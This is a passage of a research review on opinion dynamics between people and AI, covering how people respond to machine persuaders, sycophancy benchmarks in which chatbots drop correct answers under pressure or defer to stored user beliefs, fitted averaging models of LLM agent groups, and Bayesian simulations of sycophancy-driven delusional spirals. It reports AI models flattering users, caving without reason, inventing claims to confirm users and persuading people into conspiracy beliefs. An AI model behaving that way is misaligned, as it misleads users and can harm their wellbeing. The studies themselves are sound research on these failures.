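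The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts this kind of return because its pull towards the starting opinion continues after the partner has left. Without further influence, a person loses a fraction $\theta$ of the remaining shift in every round. If a round is a month and 40% of the shift survives the first one, then $\theta = 0.6$, and after ten months $0.4^{10}$ of the shift should remain, or about 0.01%. The observed 14% is over a thousand times as much. The studies used different models and samples, but no plausible adjustment for those differences closes the gap. It looks as if most of the shift fades within weeks while a small part becomes the person's new starting point, which the standard model does not allow. The DeGroot model and simple Bayesian updating err in the opposite direction, because they predict no fading without new input.

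A second conversation can reverse the effect of the first much faster than waiting for it to fade. After an AI without safeguards had talked people into a conspiracy theory, an AI told them in another conversation they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the experiment.

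## How people respond to a machine rather than a person

An AI that sends longer messages with more claims would probably be more persuasive than a person even if listeners treated the two alike. To test whether listeners treat them differently, researchers keep the message the same and change only what the listener believes about its source. They either present a machine as a person or show the same text under different labels.

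### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but an LLM wrote every reply, under instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

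They also argued less. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer reasons in defence of their own position. Tomaino explains this with a chain of three steps:

1. People think an AI cannot change its mind. Participants in pilot studies rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many said that it had no real opinion or a hard-coded one.
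2. Much of the satisfaction in arguing comes from changing the other side's mind, so people see little point in arguing with an AI.
3. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe. Those who don't argue have fewer such reasons and are easier to move.

The first belief is often wrong, since many chatbots drop a correct answer when a user objects, but people's expectations are what matter here.

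The researchers tested the chain by interfering with it in three ways. Telling participants that the AI was open to persuasion made them argue more and reduced the AI's advantage. Giving them the goal of persuading their partner had the same effects. The advantage disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not reply to. The first result has another possible explanation, because an AI that can be talked out of its position may also seem less knowledgeable. The second is harder to explain this way, since the goal changed nothing about the AI. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of an AI's persuasiveness they account for.

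In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, arguing back would appear as a higher stubbornness $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the person who starts at 0.2 and talks to a partner fixed at 0.8 settles at 0.5. If believing that the partner is a machine lowers $\theta$ to 0.4, they settle at $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, even though the partner has said the same things. The model normally treats stubbornness as a fixed trait of a person, but here it depends on who the person thinks they are talking to.

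This also complicates the comparison between AI and debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its messages, the people it was trying to persuade rated it 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. Some of the drop in persuasion could therefore have come from people arguing back more, not only from the AI making fewer claims. The shift in ratings is small, though, so arguing back is unlikely to be the main explanation.

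People are not always easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which belief fell whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. Perhaps people have fewer objections to specific facts about a conspiracy theory than to an opinion on exercise.

People may also not believe what researchers tell them about their partner. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) promised participants that the study involved no deception. Everyone who chatted with an LLM believed it was one, but only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed they had. If a third of the participants in a "human" condition think they are talking to a machine and behave accordingly, the experiment will show only about two thirds of the true difference between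 how people respond to humans and to machines.

### Labels on AI-written messages

If people resist less because they don't argue back, the source should matter little when they can't reply. A test of AI labels fits this prediction. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, another saw a label naming a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

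Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The experiment had no control group without a message, so some of this rise may be drift, but drift should be the same under every label. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. It differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. These results rule out a large penalty for AI authorship, but not one of up to 30% of the average rise. Older participants reacted about 3 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

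Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the comparison with no label is the relevant one for policy, because laws that require AI labels would leave human writing unlabelled. They used evidence-based messages on topics about which few people have firm views. A personal story might lose more of its persuasiveness if readers learned that a machine had made it up.

Labels can change what people think of a source without changing its influence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which disclosing that a text came from an AI lowered trust. In sales conversations, disclosure does seem to affect behaviour. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but customers bought less once it disclosed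 that it was a machine. One plausible reason for the difference is that a customer can end the conversation, whereas survey participants read the message whatever its label, so a label may affect whether people listen more than how much the message influences them once they do.

### Weight on advice

Judgements with a number for an answer allow a more exact comparison. In what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a person gives an estimate before and after seeing an adviser's, and the weight on advice is

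$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Someone who first guesses that an image contains 200 dots, sees advice of 240 and settles on 214 has a weight on advice of $14/40 = 0.35$. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close.

How much weight advice deserves depends on its accuracy. Suppose that the person's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the adviser's have variance $\tau^2$, and the two are independent and average zero. The final estimate then has error variance

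$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\tau^2$$

which is smallest at $w^* = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. For an adviser who is as accurate as the person, $w^*$ is 0.5. For one with half the error variance, it is 0.67. Giving a machine more weight than a person is therefore sensible if the machine is more accurate, and a bias only if it isn't.

### When people follow algorithms more, and when less

Researchers have found biases both against and in favour of algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm aversion as a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform people, and algorithm appreciation as following the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. Which bias appears depends on the context, and experts in a field tend to be more averse to algorithms.

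The type of task is one part of that context. In Riva and colleagues' dot-counting experiment, the 177 participants moved towards the AI's estimate more often than towards the human's. According to Hedrih, they also said they thought the AI was more accurate. A second experiment, with 102 participants, used ambiguous pictures from the card game Dixit. Each picture came with two concepts that earlier raters had found equally fitting, one supposedly proposed by an AI and the other by a human. The human had more influence in this experiment, but when asked which source was more informative, about as many participants chose the AI as the human. They seem to have followed the human for some reason other than thinking that a human knew better. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) likewise cites work by Castelo and colleagues that found more aversion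 on subjective tasks.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were confident in their own planning asked for AI advice less often and followed it less closely, while those who were confident in the AI did the opposite.

The classic finding on algorithm aversion is that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how this works in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, an LLM adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth discussion measured how much participants still relied on it.

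When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that chance could explain. The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary study got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice themselves. They relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, rather than coming to trust it as it proved helpful, and only evidence of mistakes reduced their reliance. Appreciation and aversion may therefore partly be the same people's responses before and after they see a machine make mistakes.

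In another of these experiments, participants followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased the LLMs' influence more than the humans'. But the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the gap reflects both what people believe about machines and how the LLMs' messages differed from the humans'.

Explanations from a machine can make people rely on it more without helping them judge when it is right. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of GPT-4o's prediction. Adding a written explanation made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong, and did not improve people's accuracy, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial.

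People can also rate a machine's advice much more highly than a person's without following it any more closely. Maier and colleagues asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the LLM as more trustworthy than the human and its advice as more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

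We can infer little from this result about how much weight people gave to each adviser, because the advice was nearly the same. When advisers suggested an amount, the LLM suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. A person who planned to give £26 and heard a suggestion of £36 would give £29 if they gave the advice a weight of 0.3, and £31 if they gave it a weight of 0.5. This experiment could not detect a gap of £2, since each average had a margin of error of about £4. The researchers also didn't tell the advisers to raise donations, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did tell theirs to in the study where AI beat professional canvassers.

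### Returning the favour

The weight people give each other's advice depends on more than its accuracy. *Reciprocity of social influence* (Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring, 2018) showed that people listen more to those who listen to them. Participants saw 91 dots flash up in quick succession, marked where the first had appeared, and then saw a partner's estimate. They revised their own estimate on one trial and watched the partner revise on the next. The partner was always an algorithm with the same accuracy, but it moved about half of the way towards the participant's estimate in one part of the experiment and only 7% of the way in another.

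Thirty participants believed that this partner was a person. They gave it about 0.065 more weight, or roughly 0.37 compared with 0.31, in the part where it gave more weight to their estimates. The partner's weight on their estimates was 0.43 higher in that part than in the other, so people returned about 15% of the extra influence they received. The averaging models of the first section leave out this modest effect because they treat $w_{ij}$ as fixed, whereas here it rises with $w_{ji}$.

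Relying less on a partner that ignored them also made no sense as a way for participants to be accurate. Whether the partner listened was unrelated to how good its estimates were, and participants rated its performance about the same in both parts. They rated their own performance lower when it ignored them, which should have made them rely on it more. Mahmoodi and colleagues attribute the effect to a norm of reciprocity, which makes it a case of normative influence.

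Another thirty participants did the same task but knew that their partner was a computer. They did not reciprocate, and most of them leaned slightly the other way. They nonetheless gave the computer more weight overall, 0.42 compared with 0.34 for the supposed person. Since the partner was built to be about as accurate as a typical participant, the best weight was roughly 0.5, so those who thought they had a computer came closer to it. By the formula above, a weight of 0.34 leaves the error variance about 10% above its minimum, and a weight of 0.42 only about 3% above. (The formula overstates the benefit on trials where participants felt sure, because the partner's estimate then stayed close to theirs and was not independent.)

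The extra weight that people give computers varies. In a related task in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, 36 people who knew their partner was an algorithm gave it a weight of only 0.28.

Reciprocity gives a person who yields more influence, whereas in Tomaino's results an AI that people consider persuadable loses some. A difference between the tasks could explain these opposite effects, because people cannot argue with their partner in the dot task. People have a reason to argue with a partner who might yield, and to return the favour once the partner has yielded. Both could happen in a conversation with a chatbot that gives way easily.

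It is not yet known whether people feel any obligation to return a favour to a chatbot, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with an LLM. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* notes that research has mostly assumed that people's reliance on robots depends almost entirely on the robots' performance, and argues that reciprocity may matter too. A chatbot that writes "you're right, I hadn't considered that" acknowledges the user's influence much more explicitly than a moving dot does.

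### Are computers social actors?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings. This view, known as "computers are social actors", predicts that people will treat a talking machine much like a person. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), which draws on this work, found that 200 Hebrew-speaking participants adopted the views of LLMs and humans on controversial policies to a similar extent, though a study of that size could miss a moderate difference.

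The experiments that hold the message constant do not follow a single pattern:

| Experiment | What people received | Could they argue back? | More influential source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Conversation about an opinion | Yes | AI |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Message about a policy | No | No detectable difference |
| Mahmoodi and colleagues | Position of a dot | No | Computer |
| Riva and colleagues, first experiment | Number of dots | No | AI |
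| Riva and colleagues, second experiment | Meaning of a picture | No | Human |
| Zhong and colleagues, first study | Medical diagnosis | No | Human, slightly |

Counterarguing cannot be the whole explanation, because machines also had more influence in two tasks that presented no arguments. Both were perceptual tasks with a right answer, and people may expect a machine to be better at them. Zhong and colleagues removed that reason for preferring the AI by telling participants that humans and AI were equally accurate, and the human advisers then had slightly more influence. A belief that machines are good at measuring and a reluctance to argue with them would together explain most of the results in the table.

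Neither result fits well with the idea that people treat computers as social actors. People withheld an argument and a returned favour from the machine, though they readily gave both to what they believed was a person. Equal influence, as in the test of labels, is weak evidence for the idea, because a reader who judges a message only by its evidence would also be influenced equally, whoever wrote it.

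Social cues evidently don't cancel out what people believe about the thing producing them. The strongest defence of the older view is that a computer that only displays dots gives people hardly any social cues to respond to, while a chatbot gives them many. Jones and colleagues offer suggestive support: of all the strategies their advisers used, flattery was the one most associated with success, and most of those advisers were LLMs. But Tomaino's participants were also talking to a fluent LLM, and the label alone was enough to make them argue less.

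### Playing the part of an LLM

If people's beliefs about machines affect how easily machines persuade them, changing those beliefs might protect them. Simple disclosure has little effect, whether as a label or as the advance warning that Costello and colleagues gave in their experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a more thorough method, a tutorial called LLMimic in which users play an LLM going through the usual stages of training, from predicting the next word to picking the response that a reward model prefers. After each choice, they see their score change as an LLM's would in training. Of the 274 American participants, about half did the tutorial and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get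 money out of them for no particular cause, and the third steered them towards certain hotels in a booking system.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which means the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. If half of the comparison group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be, because odds of 1 to 1 would fall to 0.58 to 1. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

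Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so greater distrust is an unlikely explanation. Fan and colleagues also taught users about persuasion itself. The tutorial included examples of manipulation, had users pick persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details. Any of this might also help against a human persuader, but the study tested only AI persuaders. A comparison group that learned the same persuasion techniques without playing the role of an LLM would show whether understanding the machine adds anything.

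Among participants who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 compared with $61). These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that people gave more selectively rather than refusing in general. There is little sign so far that the tutorial made people argue back. The tutorial group exchanged 7.3 turns on average with the agent that had no cause, compared with 6.9 in the comparison group, a difference well within chance.

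## How AI systems yield to the people they talk with

A person can change a chatbot's stated view in three ways. They can offer evidence or an argument. They can apply pressure without giving a new reason to revise the answer, by objecting, insisting or sounding upset. Or they can approve of answers that agree with them, which changes nothing at the time but may shape the model later if its developer trains on that approval.

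*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to distinguish evidence from pressure. A user suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately, and the model replies that a missed deadline doesn't establish intent. If the user then writes that they need the model to take their side, the model should keep its view. If the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding work, the model should revise its view. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy doesn't distinguish giving in to pressure from responding to evidence.

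### Objections without a reason

The simplest pushback test is to ask "are you sure?" after every answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this question alone changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. The models didn't necessarily become less accurate, because some of the answers they dropped may have been wrong.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested how four small open models responded when their answers were challenged. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, was told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", wrote a reply and chose again. The cave rate is the share of right answers the model abandoned, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers it corrected. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or word fragments), it caved on 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its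 wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it caved on 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

If $a$ is the model's accuracy before the objection, $k$ its cave rate and $c$ its correction rate, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Objections therefore help when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is $43.2/(43.2+13.6)$, or 76%, and the model started at 66%. A model with the same two rates that started above 76% would have lost accuracy, because it would have had more right answers to abandon.

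The objection itself may have contributed little to the gain, because the models gave their first answer as a single letter and could write out their reasoning only after the user objected. A neutral request to think the question through might have corrected just as many mistakes.

Bayes' rule shows how much an objection should change a model's confidence in its answer. In Lee's test, the same objection followed every answer, so it carried no information about whether the answer was right. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then triples the odds that the answer is wrong, and a model's confidence should fall from 90% to 75%. That is a good reason to check the answer, but not to abandon it if the check finds no error. Qwen3-4B nonetheless abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had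 given a probability of at least 90%.

Models also differ greatly in how easily they yield. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. A bare objection overturned 38.6% of these answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Mistral and Gemma yielded more often when the user stated a specific wrong opinion, while Llama yielded about as often either way.

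### Pressure over a whole conversation

Real users repeat themselves, cite their experience and mention how they feel. In the FIGS test, an LLM plays such a user for five messages, following a plan but adapting to the tested model's replies. Another LLM then judges whether the tested model gave way without good reason, flattered the user or endorsed more than the evidence supported. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 390 of these scenarios on eight current models. These are the failure rates for the four models that they also tested with a prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth:

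| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy and warmth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate under the ordinary prompt, at 26.2%. The most common fault was yielding to pressure, which occurred in 33% of conversations on average, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. No model ever broke the rule about revising its view in light of good evidence, but the models also changed their views when given no reason to.

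These rates don't show how often chatbots yield in everyday use. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that version. This made the test harder than ordinary conversation, especially for DeepSeek.

A prompt that asked only for accuracy reduced sycophancy further, to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but it made their replies colder. In separate scenarios about emotional support, Gemini's rate of ignoring, distorting or overriding what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Instructions don't always help. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, its cave rate barely changed, but that model is much smaller and its replies were limited to 96 tokens.

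*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on decisions that people were facing. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the person's initial leaning than against it. Sycophancy did not clearly increase from older models to newer ones.

### What persists

A person who changes their mind takes the new opinion into their next conversation, though most of the change fades over weeks or months. An LLM instead works from the text of the conversation so far, so the exact words of a claim the user made ten messages ago can still influence it. That influence is gone in a new conversation without stored memory, because chatting doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) describes influence between LLM agents as stateless, meaning that it depends only on the current prompt. The DeGroot model assumes that each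 party carries its opinion from one round to the next, but an LLM does this only if the prompt contains that opinion.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which puts the user's old opinions back into the prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models neutral questions along with notes that included the user's beliefs. The median model deferred to those beliefs inappropriately on 97.8% of the questions, and the best one, GPT-5.2, on 59%. These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that caused failures, and counted a question as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Still, failures fell substantially when they removed the notes. When they passed on only the notes that closely matched the question, the strictest setting cut the average failure rate from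 88% to 14%, but models then failed on 97% of the questions for which a note would have been useful.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison by asking factual questions with and without a mistaken memory in the prompt, such as the user's school having taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2% when such memories were included. In terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a stored note sets a new starting opinion for the next conversation. The note doesn't fade, so a belief the user mentioned in passing months ago can have as much influence as one mentioned yesterday.

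Changing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to a lasting change of mind, but it affects everyone who uses the model. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) fine-tuned an LLM on strongly opinionated statements, some of them misinformation. When copies of the model then talked to each other, the opinion they converged on had shifted toward those statements.

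### Fitting averaging models to LLM agents

To test the averaging models on LLMs, researchers set up groups of agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and message history. Every agent gets a starting opinion, reads what others have written and writes a new message, over many rounds. The researchers convert each message into a number and look for the weights that best predict each round from the one before. In the notation used earlier, they choose $W$ and $\Theta$ to minimise

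$$\sum_t \big\| x(t+1) - (I-\Theta)\,W x(t) - \Theta\, x(0) \big\|^2$$

Setting $\Theta$ to zero gives the DeGroot version.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five copies of a model discuss what kind of person "Noah" is, each starting with a different opinion, from strongly positive to strongly negative. A sentiment classifier scored their messages over 20 rounds. DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost exactly, with a total squared error of 0.009. Qwen2.5 fitted fairly well (0.107), GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 less well, and Mistral Large worst (1.10).

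For the Friedkin-Johnsen version, the researchers kept each agent's first message in its prompt. The fit was worse than in the DeGroot version for all five models. The Friedkin-Johnsen model includes the DeGroot model as a special case, so it could not have fit the same data worse. The added text had changed how the agents behaved.

A close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. With five agents, the DeGroot model has 20 free weights, and if the agents agree after a few rounds, almost any averaging rule will reproduce the rest of the discussion. Probine and colleagues used a harder test by predicting discussions that they had not used for fitting. Their groups of 30 agents, based on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted the discussions no better than the DeGroot model did. The weight on the starting opinion,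 $\lambda_0$, never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly restated each agent's starting stance. The weight on the model's built-in opinion $b$ was between 0.17 and 0.37.

These weights largely determine where a group ends up. If all agents start at the same opinion $x_0$, they settle at

$$x^* = \frac{\lambda_0 x_0 + \lambda_b b}{\lambda_0 + \lambda_b}$$

For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted values are $\lambda_0 = 0.038$, $\lambda_b = 0.289$ and $b = 0.85$, with opinions measured from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A group that started at −0.5, with no supporters among its members, would therefore move from moderate opposition to fairly strong support, ending at about 0.69.

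*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents based mainly on Gemini reached a consensus but did not follow the DeGroot model. The consensus depended strongly on the language model's bias on the topic, and it was stronger when the prompt told agents how much weight to give each other. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) separately tested three assumptions of classical consensus models in 73,080 exchanges across eight AI models and found that all three failed.

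The choice of topic probably explains much of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who chose a fictional person so that the models would have no existing opinion of him. Plain averaging may describe LLMs quite well when they have no opinion of their own to return to.

### Peer pressure

Agents in these discussions read each other's arguments, but in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave a model only a count of opinions. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question and that a certain share of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, and told it to take this into account in its final answer.

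As the share of peers who disagreed grew, the model's probability of switching stayed low at first, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. If the model simply averaged, the probability would rise in proportion to that share. On questions about green energy, Gemini switched half the time when about 74% of its peers disagreed, averaged over all versions of the question. For GPT-4o mini, the threshold was only 40–50%, so disagreement from a minority of peers could be enough to make it switch.

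The wording of the question mattered about as much as the choice of model. Asked whether it valued green energy, Gemini switched from an assigned "yes" at 85% disagreement and from an assigned "no" at 63%. Asked about its positive feelings towards green energy, it switched from "yes" at 63% but from "no" only at 93%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare such asymmetries to human biases, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation is that the model never held the assigned answers. Without an assigned answer, a chatbot would probably say that it values green energy but deny having feelings about it, and Gemini moved more easily towards those answers.

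Thresholds like these can prevent a group from reaching consensus. In one simulation, 100 agents could all see each other's answers to a question about feelings, and 80% started with "yes". The group never became unanimous, because the agents who started with "no" faced about 80% disagreement and needed about 95% to switch. When 80% started with "no", the agents who started with "yes" faced more than the 55% disagreement they needed to switch, and every run ended in agreement. The DeGroot model would predict consensus in both cases.

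In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied homophily, the tendency of agents to be connected to others who share their opinion. Agents based on Llama 3.2 drifted towards agreeing that it is the same ship, even when 70% of them had started out strongly disagreeing, as long as they often met agents with the opposing view. Agents based on Gemma 3 hardly changed their opinions in 100 rounds of debate, whatever the network, but those in well-mixed groups shifted substantially when the prompt also included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions.

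### What a stubbornness value describes

If stubbornness were a fixed trait of an LLM, a model should have about the same value in different company. He and colleagues also ran a discussion with one agent from each of their five models, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Stubbornness among its own copies | Stubbornness in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
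| Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The model that was least stubborn in a group of its own copies was the only one that was noticeably stubborn in the mixed group. These estimates are noisy, and each agent in the mixed group had only one starting opinion, but they don't support the idea that stubbornness is a fixed trait.

The prompt can make an even larger difference. Cau and colleagues' Gemma agents kept their starting opinions almost perfectly until they learned what their neighbours thought, which corresponds to a stubbornness close to 1 in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In Probine and colleagues' discussions, Gemma agents gave their starting opinions a weight of at most 0.015. The weight these agents gave their neighbours also varied by topic, from 0.16 on gun control to 0.02 on vaccines. A fitted value therefore applies to a particular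 combination of model, prompt, topic and conversation partners, and researchers should estimate it again if they change any of these.

### From LLM agents to people

There is good reason to doubt that weights fitted to groups of LLMs apply when one party is a person. He et al. told their agents to act like real people and said they didn't need to be polite, whereas a chatbot usually has the role of a helpful assistant. Training may also teach a model to defer to users but not to others whose messages appear in its prompt.

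LLM agents are imperfect substitutes for the human participants too. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites research in which LLMs' opinions differed from those of many US demographic groups, and agents told to argue for a perspective drifted back towards the model's own biases. The pushback tests have a milder version of this problem, because their users are scripts or other LLMs. Sycophancy rates in *FIGS* hardly changed when a different LLM played the user, which is somewhat reassuring.

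Research on conversations with users and research on groups of agents seem to disagree. Models often give way to a user, but in groups of agents they return to a built-in opinion. This may be partly because copies of the same model share that opinion and reinforce it in each other, which an insistent user doesn't do.

An experiment with real people could test predictions based on the fitted weights. Suppose a user whose opinion stays at −1 talks to a Gemma 3 agent that starts at its built-in opinion and gives the user the same weight it gave its neighbours. The agent should move from 0.40 to about −0.28 on gun control, but only from 0.57 to about 0.50 on vaccines. If it moved much further on vaccines, the most likely reason would be that it defers more to users than to other agents.

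## When a chatbot agrees too much: Bayesian models of the conversation

A user who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and who mistakes a chatbot's repetition of their own view for independent advice, grows more confident with every reply. Researchers suspect that this causes delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes highly confident of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. In one case, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say that AI has harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases.

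That number shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people come forward voluntarily and nobody knows how many don't. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. The cases also don't establish that chatbots caused the beliefs. As Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* points out, people had delusions about radios and satellites long before chatbots existed. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers and often agrees. A model can at least show whether agreement alone could produce such confidence.

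### One round of the conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is $H=1$ (safe) and the false one is $H=0$ (dangerous). Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.7 voices that opinion 70% of the time.
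2. The bot privately collects two data points on the question, such as a study that found no link with autism and a report of a severe allergic reaction. It doesn't know the true answer either.
3. The bot mentions one data point. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
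4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate $\pi$ is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. For real models, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50–70%. If the user changes their mind, the next sycophantic reply supports the new opinion, because the bot does not aim to convince the user of anything.

A catastrophic delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer reaches 99% within 100 rounds. This threshold represents a level of confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

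### From even odds to 99 percent

Each data point favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. A user who trusts the bot therefore multiplies the odds on an answer by $(3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5$ whenever a reply supports it. Starting from even odds, the odds after $n$ more replies for the false answer than against it are

$$\frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

Eleven net confirmations give odds of 86 to 1, or 98.9%. The twelfth gives 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is past the threshold.

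An impartial bot rarely produces such a run. Even with no limit on rounds, the chance that its misleading replies ever outnumber its accurate ones by 12 is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%.

If the bot is always sycophantic and free to invent data, every reply supports what the user has just said. The user is equally likely to voice either answer first. The bot's reply raises their belief in that answer to 60%, which makes them more likely to voice it again and have it confirmed again. Under the model's rules, one reply raises the chance that the user eventually becomes certain of that answer from 50% to 74%, and a second reply in the same direction raises it to 90%. Half of all users become certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, depending mostly on what they happened to say in the first few rounds.

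Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1. As the rate increased, the share of conversations that ended in catastrophic spirals rose from almost nothing to 50%. Even at a rate of 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. The model's rules imply spirals in about 31% of conversations at a rate of 0.5.

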